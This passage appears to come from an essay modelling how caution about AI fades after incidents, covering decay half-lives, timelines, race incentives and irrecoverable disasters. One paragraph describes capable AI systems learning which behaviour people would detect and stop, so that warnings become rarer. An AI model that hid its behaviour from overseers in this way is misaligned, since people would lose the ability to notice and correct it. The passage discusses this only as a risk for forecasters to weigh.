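Incidents should become more common as caution falls, so *r* depends on caution. Suppose incidents happen every two years when there is no added caution, and each jump's worth of caution prevents one incident a decade. With a three-year half-life, caution averages 1.5 jumps and incidents happen about every 2.9 years. If the half-life is cut to 1.5 years, average caution falls by 41 percent, instead of the 50 percent it would fall if *r* were fixed, because incidents now happen every 2.4 years and restore caution more often.

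Forecasters also have to subtract the caution that would have arisen without the incident. Suppose an incident raises caution from 20 to 60 on a scale of 100, and three years later it is still 50. If the growing power of AI would have raised it to 40 by then anyway, the incident's remaining effect is 10 points, a quarter of the initial 40-point rise. Anthropic's latest training delay, for example, was a form of caution that followed no particular incident. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that growing wealth also increases caution, because it makes people more willing to pay for safety.

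### Short and long timelines

How soon AI becomes dangerous determines which assumption matters most. The table starts with a single incident and a three-year half-life, then changes one assumption at a time. Each figure is average caution as a percentage of the original jump.

| Assumption | Over 2 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One incident, three-year half-life | 80% | 28% |
| The jump is twice as large | 160% | 56% |
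| The half-life is eight years | 92% | 56% |
| The response starts a year late | 45% | 28% |
| Drift halves a rule's effect every two years | 59% | 12% |
| An equal incident happens halfway through | 125% | 52% |

Over two years, the size and speed of the response matter far more than its half-life. Starting a year late removes almost half of the caution, while extending the half-life from three years to eight adds only 12 points. Over 15 years, the late start makes almost no difference, and the longer half-life helps as much as doubling the size of the response.

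Several recent forecasts have short timelines. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests that the median arrival date for superintelligence might be early 2028 if nobody slows development, and argues that avoiding catastrophe may therefore require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. If so, a regulation that takes four years to write would come too late, however long it might have lasted. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a slower model, in which AI improves only gradually at research whose value is hard to measure. It still predicts that AI will outperform top human experts by February 2029 if there is no deliberate slowdown.

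On timelines this short, the main question is what makes *J* large. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, people have to see the incident as far outside what they thought plausible, blame it on AI, and turn against further development. A credible policy also has to be ready, which fits Romano's account of crisis laws.

Even a terrible incident might change some people's views very little. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study of how people would react to incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Skeptics' estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent.

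A measure that sounds strict may also cause little delay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of the 60-day wait that Amodei has proposed for all frontier developers. They estimated that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hopes that slowing development could add a year or two, three to six times as long. Forecasters should therefore measure *J* by how much it reduces or delays the danger, not by how many days a company waits.

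Decay matters much more if a slowdown succeeds, because a short timeline then becomes a long one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Gan's summary of the plan, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. If the caution behind the deal had a three-year half-life and nothing renewed it, 25 percent would remain when the pause began and 8 percent when it ended. With an eight-year half-life, the figures would be 59 and 39 percent.

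An agreement that lasted as long as the longest of Gan's examples above would cover about half of the five-year pause, though cheaper monitoring and joint safety research might together extend it. Another difficulty is that the plan puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would therefore not yet have adapted to national rules and gained a reason to defend them. The AI Futures Project now says it may be better in practice to start with domestic regulation.

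### Why AI caution might last longer

Decades can pass between major oil spills or reactor accidents, but AI incidents could happen every few months, and at that rate even a public that forgets quickly would remain cautious. Suppose caution has a one-year half-life and every incident adds the same amount. If incidents come every two years, then in the long run caution falls to a third of that amount before each new incident. If they come every six months, it stays above 2.4 times that amount.

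That calculation is too optimistic if people get used to incidents. If incidents change minds only when they seemed implausible beforehand, the fifth break-in by an AI model will change fewer minds than the first. A run of similar incidents might therefore sustain caution only if they become more serious.

AI could also hold people's attention between incidents. Few people thought about oil-train brakes in a normal week, but many now use AI at work or worry that it will replace them. *Warning shots* argues that job losses could create the political will to stop AI even without a loss-of-control disaster. But that attention could bring more attempts to weaken the rules, as with the Affordable Care Act. People worried about their jobs may also want rules that protect employment but do little to prevent an accident.

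Societies have held back whole technologies for decades. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have largely avoided human cloning. These examples suggest that restraint can last, but not that it is always wise or always caused by incidents. Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power may have done more harm than good, and that the objections to cloning were mainly ethical.

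### Why it might fade faster

Competition could make caution hard to maintain. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals deciding when to deploy a powerful AI. Let *V* be the value of winning if the AI is safe, *π* the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the damage to each side if it is unsafe. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, while the follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. Both payoffs include the same expected damage, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Each rival prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*.

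With *I* = 10 and *π* = 50 percent, that threshold is 20 whether the possible damage is 100 or 1,000. If the damage is 100, a planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait until *V* reached 220. Tan concludes that "warning shots" will not slow the race as long as the winner still takes everything.

In Tan's formula, however, a warning can still matter. An incident may convince developers that their AI is less likely to be safe. If their estimate of *π* falls from 50 to 25 percent, the threshold doubles from 20 to 40. An incident may also lead a government to make the winner liable for unsafe AI, and a liability of 50 would raise the original threshold from 20 to 70. Fear of a shared disaster may do little by itself to slow the race, but laws or evidence that change what each rival expects to gain can slow it.

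The rising value of AI may be a bigger problem. The ferry inspections in the earlier examples cost about the same every year, but holding back AI costs more as AI becomes more useful. Suppose a pause costs a country $10 billion in its first year and the cost doubles every year. A government willing to pay up to $80 billion a year would reach its limit in the fourth year, even if nobody had forgotten the incident. Carlsmith compares powerful AI to laboratory chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines. In a pandemic, governments would face great pressure to use them despite the danger.

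Growing wealth could have the opposite effect, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect richer societies to spend more on safety. That depends on whether people's willingness to pay grows faster than the cost of waiting. During a takeoff, that cost could double in months, and public attitudes and legislation probably wouldn't keep up.

Incidents may also become less visible as the danger grows. More capable AI systems should be better at predicting which behavior people would detect and stop, so Carlsmith expects fewer warnings from them, whether or not developers have solved the underlying problem. In the simple model, this lowers *r* without lowering the risk. Governments might take the quiet period as evidence that their precautions had worked or were no longer needed.

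### Disasters that cannot restore caution

The simple model assumes that people can always recover from an incident and become more careful, but a severe enough disaster could leave nobody able to respond. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI disaster people can learn from will almost certainly involve a system much weaker than superintelligence. There is no guarantee that such a warning will come first.

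Suppose each serious incident has a 5 percent chance of being irrecoverable. In the earlier example with feedback, a three-year half-life leads to about seven incidents in 20 years and a 29 percent chance that at least one is irrecoverable. With a half-life of 1.5 years, there are about eight incidents and the chance rises to 34 percent. Forecasters should count this risk separately, because long-run average caution covers only the cases in which people survived to become cautious again.
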